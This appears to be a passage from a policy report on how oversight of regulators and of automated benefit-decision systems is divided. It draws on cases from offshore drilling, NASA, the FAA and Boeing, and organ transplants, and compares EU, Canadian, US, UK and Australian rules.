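The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the US Interior Department created in 1982, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and enforced safety rules on the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and several million barrels of oil escaped. Carrigan, in *Structured to Fail?* (2017), recounts how quickly people settled on the explanation that an agency with a stake in drilling would not police it strictly.

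About a month after the Deepwater Horizon spill began, the Interior Department announced that it would break up the Minerals Management Service. A new office took over revenue collection in October 2010. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety.

Besides its conflicting missions, MMS had gaps in its rules and few inspectors. The rig's crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well wasn't sealed, and the presidential commission on the spill noted in 2011 that no federal rule required such a test. An Interior review in 2010 counted about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Creating a new bureau alone did not supply expertise or inspectors. In 2016 the GAO found that the safety bureau's restructuring still hadn't fixed long-standing deficiencies in how it investigated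 incidents and enforced the rules. The two bureaus also weren't fully independent of each other, because both reported to the same assistant secretary.

Interior has now reversed the split. In July 2026, the interior secretary signed an order combining the two bureaus in a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Revenue collection stays separate, according to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026).

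The Department of the Interior argues in the order that one agency can handle safety throughout a project, from leasing to rig removal. An industry association agrees. Its president told Rigzone that two agencies applying the same statute can contradict each other and cause delays (*DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*). Democrats in Congress have asked the GAO to examine whether the merger removes "the firewall between resource development and independent safety oversight" (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

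The timing makes the Democrats' worry somewhat more plausible. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, notes that a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf, so the merged agency has a numerical target for leasing. Interior says that all existing safety requirements still apply. Blowouts on the scale of Deepwater Horizon are too rare for their number to show whether the split made drilling safer, and it won't show for many years whether the merger has made drilling more dangerous.

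### Do agencies with several missions perform worse?

After the Gulf spill, politicians blamed the regulator's mixed missions, as they had with the AEC. They did so again after the 2011 Fukushima meltdown in Japan, where the nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But disasters are a poor sample, because agencies that combine missions and work well don't prompt hearings. Carrigan, a scholar of public policy, therefore tested the idea on a much wider set of agencies. The figures here come from Carrigan (2012), the doctoral dissertation behind the book.

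Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office graded almost every federal programme. Carrigan used the part of each grade that measured, from 0 to 100, whether the programme had achieved its goals. He averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes within 144 agencies, giving better-funded programmes more weight. He counted an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one non-regulatory programme.

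| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 |

Mixed agencies scored nine points lower than the others taken together. If the two groups really performed alike, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and political leaning, and was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. Adjusting for politics mattered because George W. Bush's budget office gave noticeably higher grades to agencies with a conservative reputation.

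Carrigan found no evidence in the grades for the MMS critics' assumption that regulation loses out when an agency also has something to promote. Agencies that combined regulation with other work did about equally badly at both, scoring 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. Agencies that combined several kinds of non-regulatory work mostly did no worse than agencies with one kind, so the difficulty seems to come from combining regulation with something else.

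Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), suggests that agencies with more programmes perform worse largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. For example, an official may have to help a company one day and penalise it the next. Staff in mixed agencies were also slightly less likely to strongly agree that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals (29%, compared with about 32% elsewhere).

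### Why a split may not cure the fault

Despite these results, Carrigan argues that keeping a mixed agency together can be better than splitting it. An agency's goals can conflict even when the tasks its staff do to meet them overlap. For example, the people who lease a piece of seabed and the people who inspect the rig on it both need to understand the geology and the company's plans. When Congress debated the Federal Reserve in 2010, the Fed's current and former chairmen argued that supervising banks gave it information it needed for monetary policy. Congress left most bank supervision where it was and moved only consumer protection to a new bureau.

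Splitting an agency gives each new agency a clearer purpose but makes it harder for them to share what they know. Separating missions within a single agency has the same drawback. In Carrigan's words, "correcting one problem introduces another". He thinks mixed agencies still did worse after he allowed for how well staff understood their goals because they had separated their missions internally and so lost much of the benefit of combining them.

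He also doubts that an agency's structure determines which mission it favours. Political and public pressure can decide this, and a split leaves the same politicians in place. He warned in 2017 of a harmful cycle in which governments create mixed regulators, disband them and later create them again. Interior's 2026 order completed such a cycle for offshore drilling.

Carrigan's statistics compare different agencies over the same few years and don't follow any agency through a split, so they can't show what a split would achieve. They also include only 11 agencies that did nothing but regulate. Congress may combine missions where the work is tangled and difficult, in which case those agencies would struggle under any structure.

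In *Too Many Things to Do*, the law professor Biber (2009) applies to whole agencies the kind of reasoning that Holmstrom and Milgrom applied to workers. In a passage quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), he expects agencies to do badly on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones, because they earn few rewards for success that nobody can see. By that reasoning one mission should suffer, whereas Carrigan found that both did. Biber and Carrigan may both be right, because the budget office could grade only the goals that someone had found a way to measure. An agency could neglect a danger that no programme tracked and still get a good score.

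If Biber is right, even an agency with a single mission can neglect safety when part of its work has a deadline. The NRC, for example, must decide on new reactors within 18 months under a 2025 executive order, and it faces limits on the fees it can recover if it takes longer, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Inspectors have no comparable deadline for finding a fault that nobody has noticed. The NRC is also combining its licensing and inspection teams to create a single point of accountability. This could improve communication between offices, which the 1979 inquiry criticised, but the inquiry also found that licensing had already crowded out other safety work.

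### How NASA got used to known faults

NASA didn't move safety to another agency after its two shuttle disasters. It tried to make the safety staff it already had more independent.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned that the rockets' rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged the warning, and the company's managers then overruled their engineers. Nobody thought to invite a safety official to the discussion. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that safety offices at two NASA centres worked under the people whose decisions they were supposed to check.

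The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed the rules and were not simply reckless. Hot gas had damaged seals on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, decided that it was tolerable and recommended flying again, and the next analysis started from that decision. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance". An outsider who saw the whole series at once might have been alarmed, but the people involved had come to accept the damage gradually.

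They had also looked at too little of the data. Before the launch, they discussed only the flights with seal damage, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder ones.

NASA then set up a safety office at headquarters whose director reported to the head of the agency. But the office had no direct authority over safety staff at the centres, and the shuttle programme still paid for much of the work of checking the shuttle. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, and they turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing in orbit. Columbia broke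 up on its return, and another seven people died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA first gave this role to its chief engineer, who worked through named specialists. It later spread the authority among engineering, safety and medical officials, many of them based at its centres. The projects these officials check do not fund them, but the officials remain NASA employees, and the head of the agency can overrule them.

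In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the shuttle returned safely. The two officials couldn't stop the launch, but everyone knew that they had objected and that Griffin had accepted the risk. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' objections had not reached the most senior managers.

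NASA flew the shuttle 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

### Boeing's delegated checks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't examine every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to make checks on its behalf. Those employees once answered directly to the FAA for this work. Under a newer scheme, which Boeing joined in 2009, they belong to a unit that their employer manages.

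Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA engineers responsible for assessing it didn't get a full account of the change. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people.

The FAA had the formal authority to refuse or ground the plane, but Boeing had the information. Still, the FAA knew of the danger before the second crash. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, the FAA estimated after the first crash that the fleet could suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

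The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but tightened its rules. The FAA must approve the people who join a manufacturer's unit, and must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical design features. Managers who interfere with unit members face penalties. In February 2024, an expert review required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still influence members' pay. A few weeks earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it.

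In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years. After the crashes, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some new planes. Since September 2025 it has let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, so that FAA inspectors can spend more time watching how Boeing builds the planes. A benefits agency makes a similar choice when it moves reviewers from checking individual decisions to checking software releases.

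### Separating the transplant board from its contractor

In the American organ transplant system, the government came to depend on the contractor it was meant to oversee. A 1984 law set up a national network to match donated organs with patients, and required a private non-profit to run it. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) held the contract from 1986. It ran the matching software, and its board was also the network's board, which set organ allocation rules and supervised hospitals. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversaw the contract.

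Investigations, rather than a single accident, exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement. In 2022 a Senate committee blamed screening failures and other errors for the deaths of 70 of 249 patients who had caught diseases from donated organs. The Washington Post reported the same year that UNOS treated its software code as a trade secret, and that the government would have to pay $55 million for the code if it hired another contractor. HRSA could in theory have replaced UNOS, but it might then have had no working system for matching organs.

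A law signed in September 2023 allowed HRSA to divide the work among several contractors and to separate the network's board from the company that runs the software. In 2024, HRSA hired a different contractor to support an independent board. It is unknown whether patients will get organs sooner or more safely as a result.

A Kentucky case suggests that outside access to records can reveal problems an internal review missed. A committee of the network had closed a complaint about the treatment of a brain-injured patient without taking action. HRSA reopened the matter and examined 351 cases in which the organ-collection organisation involved had permission for a donation but did not complete it. In July 2025 the health department announced that 103 of them had worrying features, including 73 in which the patient showed neurological signs incompatible with donation. HRSA did this work itself,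 so the finding is better evidence for examining records than for separating the board.

### What carries over to benefit systems

The table gives a rough judgement of what each overseer had before the reform.

| Overseer | Independence | Money | Information | Expertise | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC safety staff | No | Not under its control | Partial | Yes | Commissioners could overrule it |
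| MMS inspectors | No | Too little | Mostly from the industry | Too little | Yes |
| NASA safety staff | No | Mostly from the projects | Partial | Partial | No |
| FAA | Mostly | Too little | Mostly from Boeing | Partial | Yes |
| HRSA | Yes | Limited | Little | Too little | Only on paper |

None of the five had enough money or information of its own. MMS and the FAA already had the power to stop work, but this didn't help much because they got most of their information from the companies they regulated.

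Overseers of benefits agencies also need separate funding. If an operational unit pays for its overseer's data analysts, it can stop paying them when they ask an awkward question, as the AEC cut research on emergency cooling. The overseer also needs to be able to check the facts independently, which may cost less in a benefits agency than in aviation. The FAA would need many more engineers to repeat Boeing's tests, but a few people with full access to the records can re-examine several hundred benefit decisions.

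They should include decisions that nobody has complained about. An agency that studies only successful appeals makes the same mistake as the people who looked only at damaged seals. Suppose a third of its overturned decisions concern people with irregular hours. That is alarming if such people make up a twentieth of all claimants, but not if they make up a third.

Vaughan's account of NASA also applies to staff who work every day with outdated wage figures. A limit on wrong stops is therefore more useful if the agency writes it down before anyone gets used to the fault. When a manager decides to exceed the limit, the overseer's objection should be recorded alongside the manager's name. NASA recorded objections this way in its 2006 launch decision, although the objectors couldn't block it.

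The power to ground aircraft is harder to transfer to benefits agencies. Passengers are safe while a plane stays on the ground, but halting a payment run can harm claimants. A benefits overseer could safely halt a whole system only if payments continued at their old level in the meantime.

### What depends on visible accidents

Most of these reforms followed events that nobody could hide. Two planes of the same new Boeing model crashed within five months, investigators recovered the flight recorders, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days of the second crash. Boeing lost billions of dollars. By contrast, a benefits agency that wrongly stops payments may save money at first, and each person affected usually thinks they are the only one with the problem.

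Suppose an agency with 2,000 caseworkers stops 50,000 payments a year, and a faulty rule makes 2,000 of those stops wrong. Each caseworker will see one wrong stop a year on average, which looks like an ordinary slip. An overseer who checks 500 stops at random would expect to find about 20 wrong ones, and if most have the same cause, the pattern should be obvious. Random checks can therefore give an agency evidence that in aviation would come from an accident, but the agency has to choose to do them because there is no crash to prompt an investigation.

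The transplant network has also had a slow, scattered harm of this kind. For years, laboratories used a formula that overstated how well Black patients' kidneys were working, so many of these patients joined the waiting list too late. Each patient's result looked plausible, and only people who compared groups could see the error. After pressure from doctors and researchers, the network banned the formula, and in January 2023 it told hospitals to correct the waiting times. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 Black patients had gained credit for waiting time they should already have had, about two years each on average. Hospitals could calculate each patient's correction because they had kept the old test results.

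## Whom do current laws and rules put in charge?

Rules for software that decides benefits and care are newer than those for reactors and aircraft, and most of them leave approval with the agency that runs the system. Outsiders mainly get the power to read the agency's documents, report on it or reverse individual decisions. But Canada requires a Cabinet committee to approve the systems with the most serious effects, and the EU will let national regulators take a system out of use.

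### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 5(a) of its Annex III (reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them.

A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes as high-risk software that only flags an application for a caseworker to investigate, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Joan Pettit's error score would therefore count as high-risk if a learned model produced it. Software that ranks people for scarce hours of home care would also count.

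The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports, provided the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That condition is hard to enforce. The officials who refused Mr D's visa applications had the tribunal's decision but relied on a two-word summary of it.

The Act applies only to AI, and recital 12 excludes software that simply carries out rules people wrote. The boundary isn't sharp, because 2026 amendments list expert systems as one type of AI. But Robodebt's averaging and the automatic cancellations in the Targeted Compliance Framework would probably have fallen outside the Act.

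### Who may override or stop a system in the EU

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's main rule on human control, high-risk systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse a result in any particular situation, and can halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Australian home care algorithm, which assessors can't override, would have trouble meeting that standard if it counted as AI.

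The agency then chooses the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer (an organisation that uses a system) to pick people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also lets the deployer organise its own staff, so the overseers can belong to the operational unit. An agency could comply with the article and still give the power to stop the system to a manager who also has to clear a backlog.

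Article 26 also requires a deployer with reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights to suspend it and tell both the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. Australia's employment department took about ten months after the first warning to pause its system. A duty like this would have made that delay harder to defend, but it might not have shortened it much, because the deployer itself judges whether it has reason for concern.

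Deployers must keep a system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for decisions about benefits. The unlawful cancellations in Australia went on for almost 27 months, so an agency that kept only six months of logs would have lost most of the record before anyone looked for it.

Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, a duty that the European Commission's *Recital 96* extends to private firms providing public services. Under Article 27, they must record who the system may harm, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They send the results to the regulator but don't need its approval.

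### Where the operator certifies itself

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must certify that it meets the Act's requirements. For some biometric systems, such as face recognition, an outside certifier must take part. For benefits systems, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to check compliance itself, with no outside certifier.

The provider is often a software company, but it can be the agency itself. Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, an unofficial copy of the rules, quotes a definition that includes a public authority that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. An agency that builds its own fraud model can therefore design, test, certify and run it, a combination of duties that most finance departments would not allow for a single payment. The agency also certifies the model again after a substantial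 modification.

The Commission can later require outside certification for benefits systems. It would have to consider how well self-certification had worked and whether there were enough qualified certifiers.

Under the EU AI Act, most independent checking happens after a system is in use and is done by national regulators called market surveillance authorities. Article 74(12), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives them full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data, as far as their work requires. They can also order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Each country decides how far the authorities may fine public bodies.

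Many EU countries were slow to appoint the two authorities that the AI Act requires. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries for 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both authorities, twelve had made partial progress and six had named neither, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu.

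Equality bodies and other public defenders of fundamental rights are further along, since every member state has named them, but the 2026 amendments made them more dependent on the regulators. Under the original Act, they could request a system's documentation directly and only had to inform the regulator. Now they request it through the regulator, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws, but in a country without a regulator, they have nobody to ask under the Act.

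The amendments also divide supervision between the European Commission and national regulators. If an agency buys a benefits assistant from the same company that built the language model inside it, the Commission's AI Office will supervise the company and the national regulator will supervise the agency. If the assistant gives wrong advice, the two regulators will have to work out together whether the product or the agency's use of it was at fault. The law requires them to cooperate, whereas Australia's two agencies had no such duty in 2021. But the duty to cooperate doesn't determine which regulator must find the answer.

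### The EU's postponed start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) came into force and postponed the start for benefits systems to 2 December 2027. Legislators said the technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

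Systems already in use by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design therefore has until August 2030 to comply. If it redesigns the model in 2028 to remove a fault, the full duties apply at once. This gives agencies a reason to delay improvements, though a small correction may not count as a significant change.

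### Canada ties the signature to the harm

In the Canadian government, the rank of the person who approves an automated system depends on how much damage the system could do. The Treasury Board, a Cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply with the revised version.

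The directive covers any technology that helps an official decide or replaces the official's judgement, including hand-coded rules. It would have covered a Canadian system like Robodebt. The department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels.

| Level | Expected effect on people | Outside experts consulted | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
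|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | None required | Software may | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one | Software may | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse | At least one | A person | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | At least two | A person | Treasury Board |

Someone outside the department can block a system's release only at Level IV. The experts at lower levels may come from a university, another public body, a research group or a specialist firm. The department chooses them and must publish their review or a summary of it before the system goes live. They can't block the release, but outsiders in Missouri got a Medicaid algorithm changed before launch without having that power.

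The questionnaire is the weak point because the senior official responsible for the programme is normally also responsible for the assessment. A score above 50% of the maximum puts a system on Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the tool cuts the score by 15%. A system with an initial score of 58% would then drop to about 49%, which is Level II. It would no longer need the deputy head's approval, and software could make the final decision.

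Some reduction is reasonable, since a well-tested system is safer than an untested one. But the operator can change who must approve its system by how it describes its own safeguards. Departments must publish the completed assessments, so outsiders can at least dispute the answers.

Two other provisions address failures in the Australian cases. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage of a project, which Robodebt's compliance branch did not properly do. The government must also keep the right to inspect and test a vendor's software for audits and investigations. The directive binds federal departments but not the provinces, which run most social assistance.

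### The United States lets agencies waive the rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current federal rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. The memo covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. AI used to decide access to federal benefits usually qualifies.

An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer a way to appeal and consult the people affected. The deadline for these minimum practices was 3 April 2026, and an agency must stop using any such system that doesn't meet them.

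The agency's own chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system, but must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency then reports the waiver to OMB and publishes a summary. A waiver might be justified for a hospital system that can't pause for a new test without endangering patients. But "critical operations" is a broad phrase, and a manager with a large backlog could argue that clearing it is critical.

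Someone who didn't work directly on developing the system must review each impact assessment, but this reviewer may work for the same agency and answer to the same head. The people being overseen can easily gain control of such arrangements. For example, a chief AI officer who came from a team like DOGE could grant waivers to former colleagues, much as DOGE associates reportedly approved one another's access to data.

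An older statute, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, is stricter. It generally bars a federal agency that compares its records with another agency's from cutting someone's benefits based on a match alone. The agency must first verify the information independently, then give the person notice and time to contest it. The agency's data integrity board, which includes the inspector general (the agency's internal watchdog), must approve the matching agreement. The law allows a narrow exception to verification for data the board considers highly reliable. Robodebt asked people to explain a mismatch, but it skipped the independent verification and left them to disprove the averaged figure.

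The OMB memorandum doesn't govern the states, which run unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid, largely with federal money. Other rules limit who may decide cases in these programs. Federal law requires states to certify households for food assistance using merit-system employees, who are public servants hired and promoted on ability. Medicaid regulations let a state delegate eligibility decisions only to government bodies that apply merit standards to their staff. Similar standards apply to unemployment insurance. These rules keep political appointees and companies with a financial interest from making the decisions.

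Current laws and rules protect public employees' control over the final decision better than their control over the earlier steps. In 2006 Indiana signed a contract worth more than $1 billion with a group led by IBM to handle applications for food assistance, Medicaid and cash aid. State employees kept the final decision on eligibility, as the rules required, but the contractors ran the call centres, processed the documents and assembled the files on which those decisions depended. Many applicants lost benefits for "failure to cooperate" after paperwork went missing. The state cancelled the contract in 2009.

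The federal government has also begun asking AI developers to separate checking from operations. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and concern the firms that build AI, so they don't change a benefits agency's duties.

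### Britain's reviewers report to ministers

In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to decide a benefit claim on its own if an official is responsible for the computer's operation. Data protection law used to restrict decisions that software made alone, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed those restrictions from 5 February 2026.

An organisation may now generally make automated decisions if it tells people about them, lets them comment and contest the result, and has a person intervene on request. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, which matter for disability benefits. Other laws can authorise exceptions to these limits, and the 1998 Act may well do so for much of the benefits department's work.

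These safeguards apply only if a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define that phrase by regulation, so the government that runs the benefits system can influence which of its own decisions count as automated. The data protection regulator can demand information and order an organisation to stop unlawful processing, but it doesn't decide whether the benefit rules were applied correctly.

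The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 became law on 2 December 2025. It lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the limit. Ministers told Parliament that an official would look at these cases before anyone's benefit changed. A claimant may still qualify even when the bank has reported the balance correctly, for example if the savings are compensation that the rules ignore.

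The act also creates two independent reviewers, one for the bank searches and another for the Cabinet Office's new powers to investigate fraud against public bodies. The reviewer of the bank searches reports regularly on how DWP has used its powers, and the minister must put the report before Parliament. The minister also appoints this reviewer, who is therefore less independent than a court, though a published report is hard to suppress. Neither reviewer can halt a search or reverse a decision, and the bank-search reviewer has no general duty to examine DWP's other software, such as the models that pick out suspicious claims.

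Several years earlier, the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council (AJC) proposed a broader post. In *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, they called for a permanent statutory reviewer or regulator of welfare benefits, who would assess standards of decision-making across the benefits system and monitor automation. They also wanted DWP to publish the inputs and settings of its automated systems and, where possible, the algorithms.

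Neither of the 2025 acts created this post. Unlike a reviewer for a single power, its holder could follow a case from the bank search, through the fraud score, to the stopped payment. The holder would still need access to the records and a budget that DWP couldn't cut. The recommendation includes assessing and reporting, but no power to stop a system.

### Australia accepted the proposals but hasn't enacted them

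The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations about automated decisions in July 2023. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions. The commission said that people affected should have a clear route to review and a plain explanation of how the system works, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider creating or expanding a body with the power to monitor and audit the technical aspects and fairness of automated decisions.

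The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. Each used the word "consider", so accepting them did not commit it to much. A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as "ongoing".

The same update marked several changes to the Cabinet process as implemented. A new policy proposal must now state whether it needs legislation to be lawful, which the Robodebt proposal hid. Ministers should also learn whether the government's solicitor has reviewed and agreed with any legal advice on that question.

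The government did not fully accept a related recommendation to attach the legal advice itself to the proposal. It preferred clear summaries because it thought ministers would find them more useful. They probably would, but the officials behind Robodebt removed mention of the legal problem while redrafting a brief, and officials could do the same when writing a summary.

A public consultation on automated decisions ended in January 2025. In March 2026 there was still no general law, according to Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) found the existing rules fragmented and often voluntary. The government's policy on responsible AI, updated in December 2025, requires agencies to name accountable officials, keep an internal register and assess impacts. But it isn't legislation, and because it covers only AI, it wouldn't have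 applied to Robodebt and doesn't apply to the home care algorithm.

Chaney also describes plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. Software would calculate each person's support package, and a reviewer could reassess the person and enter new answers but could not change the result directly. The Administrative Review Tribunal, an outside body that re-decides disputed government decisions, could only order another assessment. If that account is right, the tribunal could no longer replace a wrong decision, and its review would be of little use against a faulty formula, which would produce the same result from the same answers.

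Her paper was preparation for a private member's bill in 2026 and sets out a mandatory framework for all automated decisions. Agencies would assess the risks before using a system, publish a register of their systems and disclose details such as weights and test results. In high-risk uses, a person would have to check decisions and could change them. An outside reviewer could also remake the decision without the software. Both this bill and the bill to restore the override in home care need government votes to pass the House of Representatives.

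Chaney would give oversight of the whole framework to an independent body, such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman, with adequate funding and powers. The funding and powers matter more than the choice of body. In 2017 the Ombudsman had the contradictory legal advice on Robodebt but published a report that avoided the question of whether the scheme was legal. A law that put the same office in charge would need to require it to answer questions of legality or refer them to a court or tribunal that could.

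### Who holds each power

The table's EU row describes the duties that apply from December 2027, and its Australian row describes the general position without a new law. Courts can review decisions in all five places, but usually only after someone sues.

| Rules | Who approves a system | Who can stop it | Who can see the logs | Who can reverse a decision | Does the operator certify itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
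| European Union | The provider, which may be the agency | The agency; the market surveillance authority | The agency; the authority on request; rights bodies through the authority | The agency's overseer; national appeal bodies | Yes, if it built the system |
| Canada | The department at Levels I to III; the Treasury Board at Level IV | The department | The department; federal auditors and investigators | An official; appeal bodies | Mostly, since it scores its own system |
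| United States (federal) | The agency | The agency, which must stop a system that breaks the minimum practices | The agency; its inspector general | An official; hearing officers | Yes, and it can grant itself waivers |
| United Kingdom | The department | The department; the data protection regulator, for breaches of data law | The department; the data protection regulator on demand | An official; an independent tribunal | Yes |
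| Australia | The agency, after Cabinet approval for major new policies | The agency | The agency; the Ombudsman on demand | An official; the tribunal, unless the law fixes the software's result | Yes |

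## How can permissions be divided in practice?

Most current rules let an agency decide which of its staff may change, override or stop an automated system. The agency could give every permission to the operational unit and audit the results later, or require an oversight body to approve every release. It could also divide permissions by type of action, so that the oversight body shares control only over changes that can take money away from people.

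The table describes one workable version of each arrangement.

| | Operations holds everything | A board approves every release | Powers divided by type of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | Operations, from the policy owner's instructions | Operations drafts, the board approves | Policy owner; a lawyer confirms that they match the statute |
| Signs releases | Head of operations | The board | Head of operations; the overseer also signs any release that can stop or cut payments |
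| Overrides a case | Caseworker, within limits set by operations | Caseworker, within limits approved by the board | Caseworker, with a short reason; the overseer reads a sample |
| Stops the system | Operations | Operations or the board | Either side |
| Restarts it | Operations | The board | Both together |
| Keeps the logs | Operations' IT team | IT team, with access for the board | A separate records team; neither side can edit them |
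| Time added | None | Weeks for every release | Weeks for a few releases |
| Extra staff | A few auditors | The most | Some, including experienced caseworkers |
| Blurred responsibility | Little | Each side can say the other checked | Disputes over which changes need two signatures |

The number of reviewers a board needs depends mainly on how many releases it has to read. Suppose an agency makes 240 releases a year and each reviewer can examine 30 properly. Six reviewers can handle 180, so the board either falls 60 behind each year or starts to skim. If only 40 of the 240 can stop or cut a payment, and the board reviews only those, two reviewers are enough.

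Even when permissions are divided, one person still needs to answer for the decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a guidance note on drafting Australian legislation, requires a law that authorises automated decisions to specify, by position, who is ultimately responsible for them. This is usually the minister or a senior official such as the head of the department. That person can't check thousands of decisions a day, so the agency also needs a written list of who holds each permission.

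### A data match that would stop 10,000 payments

In an invented example, the agency that pays Joan Pettit's housing supplement gets access to a register of tenancy deposits. If a landlord has closed a tenant's deposit account, the tenant has probably moved out. A new software release would compare the register with the payment file and stop the $400 monthly supplement for anyone whose deposit account has been closed. The first run would stop 10,000 payments.

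Of these people, 8,800 have moved. The other 1,200 still live in their homes. For 900 of them, including Joan, the explanation is that their building was sold, so the old landlord closed the deposit account and the new one opened another. Caseworkers who have dealt with building sales would recognise the problem, but nobody who wrote the rule has done that work.

If operations holds every permission, the match can go live in two weeks. A careful manager could test it first, but she isn't required to, and she has promised savings of $4 million a month. All 10,000 payments stop at once. Suppose a fifth of the 1,200 tenants object and get their money back within a month. The objections team corrects those 240 cases one at a time and isn't permitted to change the match. Auditors find the fault nine months after launch, by which time the agency has withheld about $3.5 million from the other 960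 tenants.

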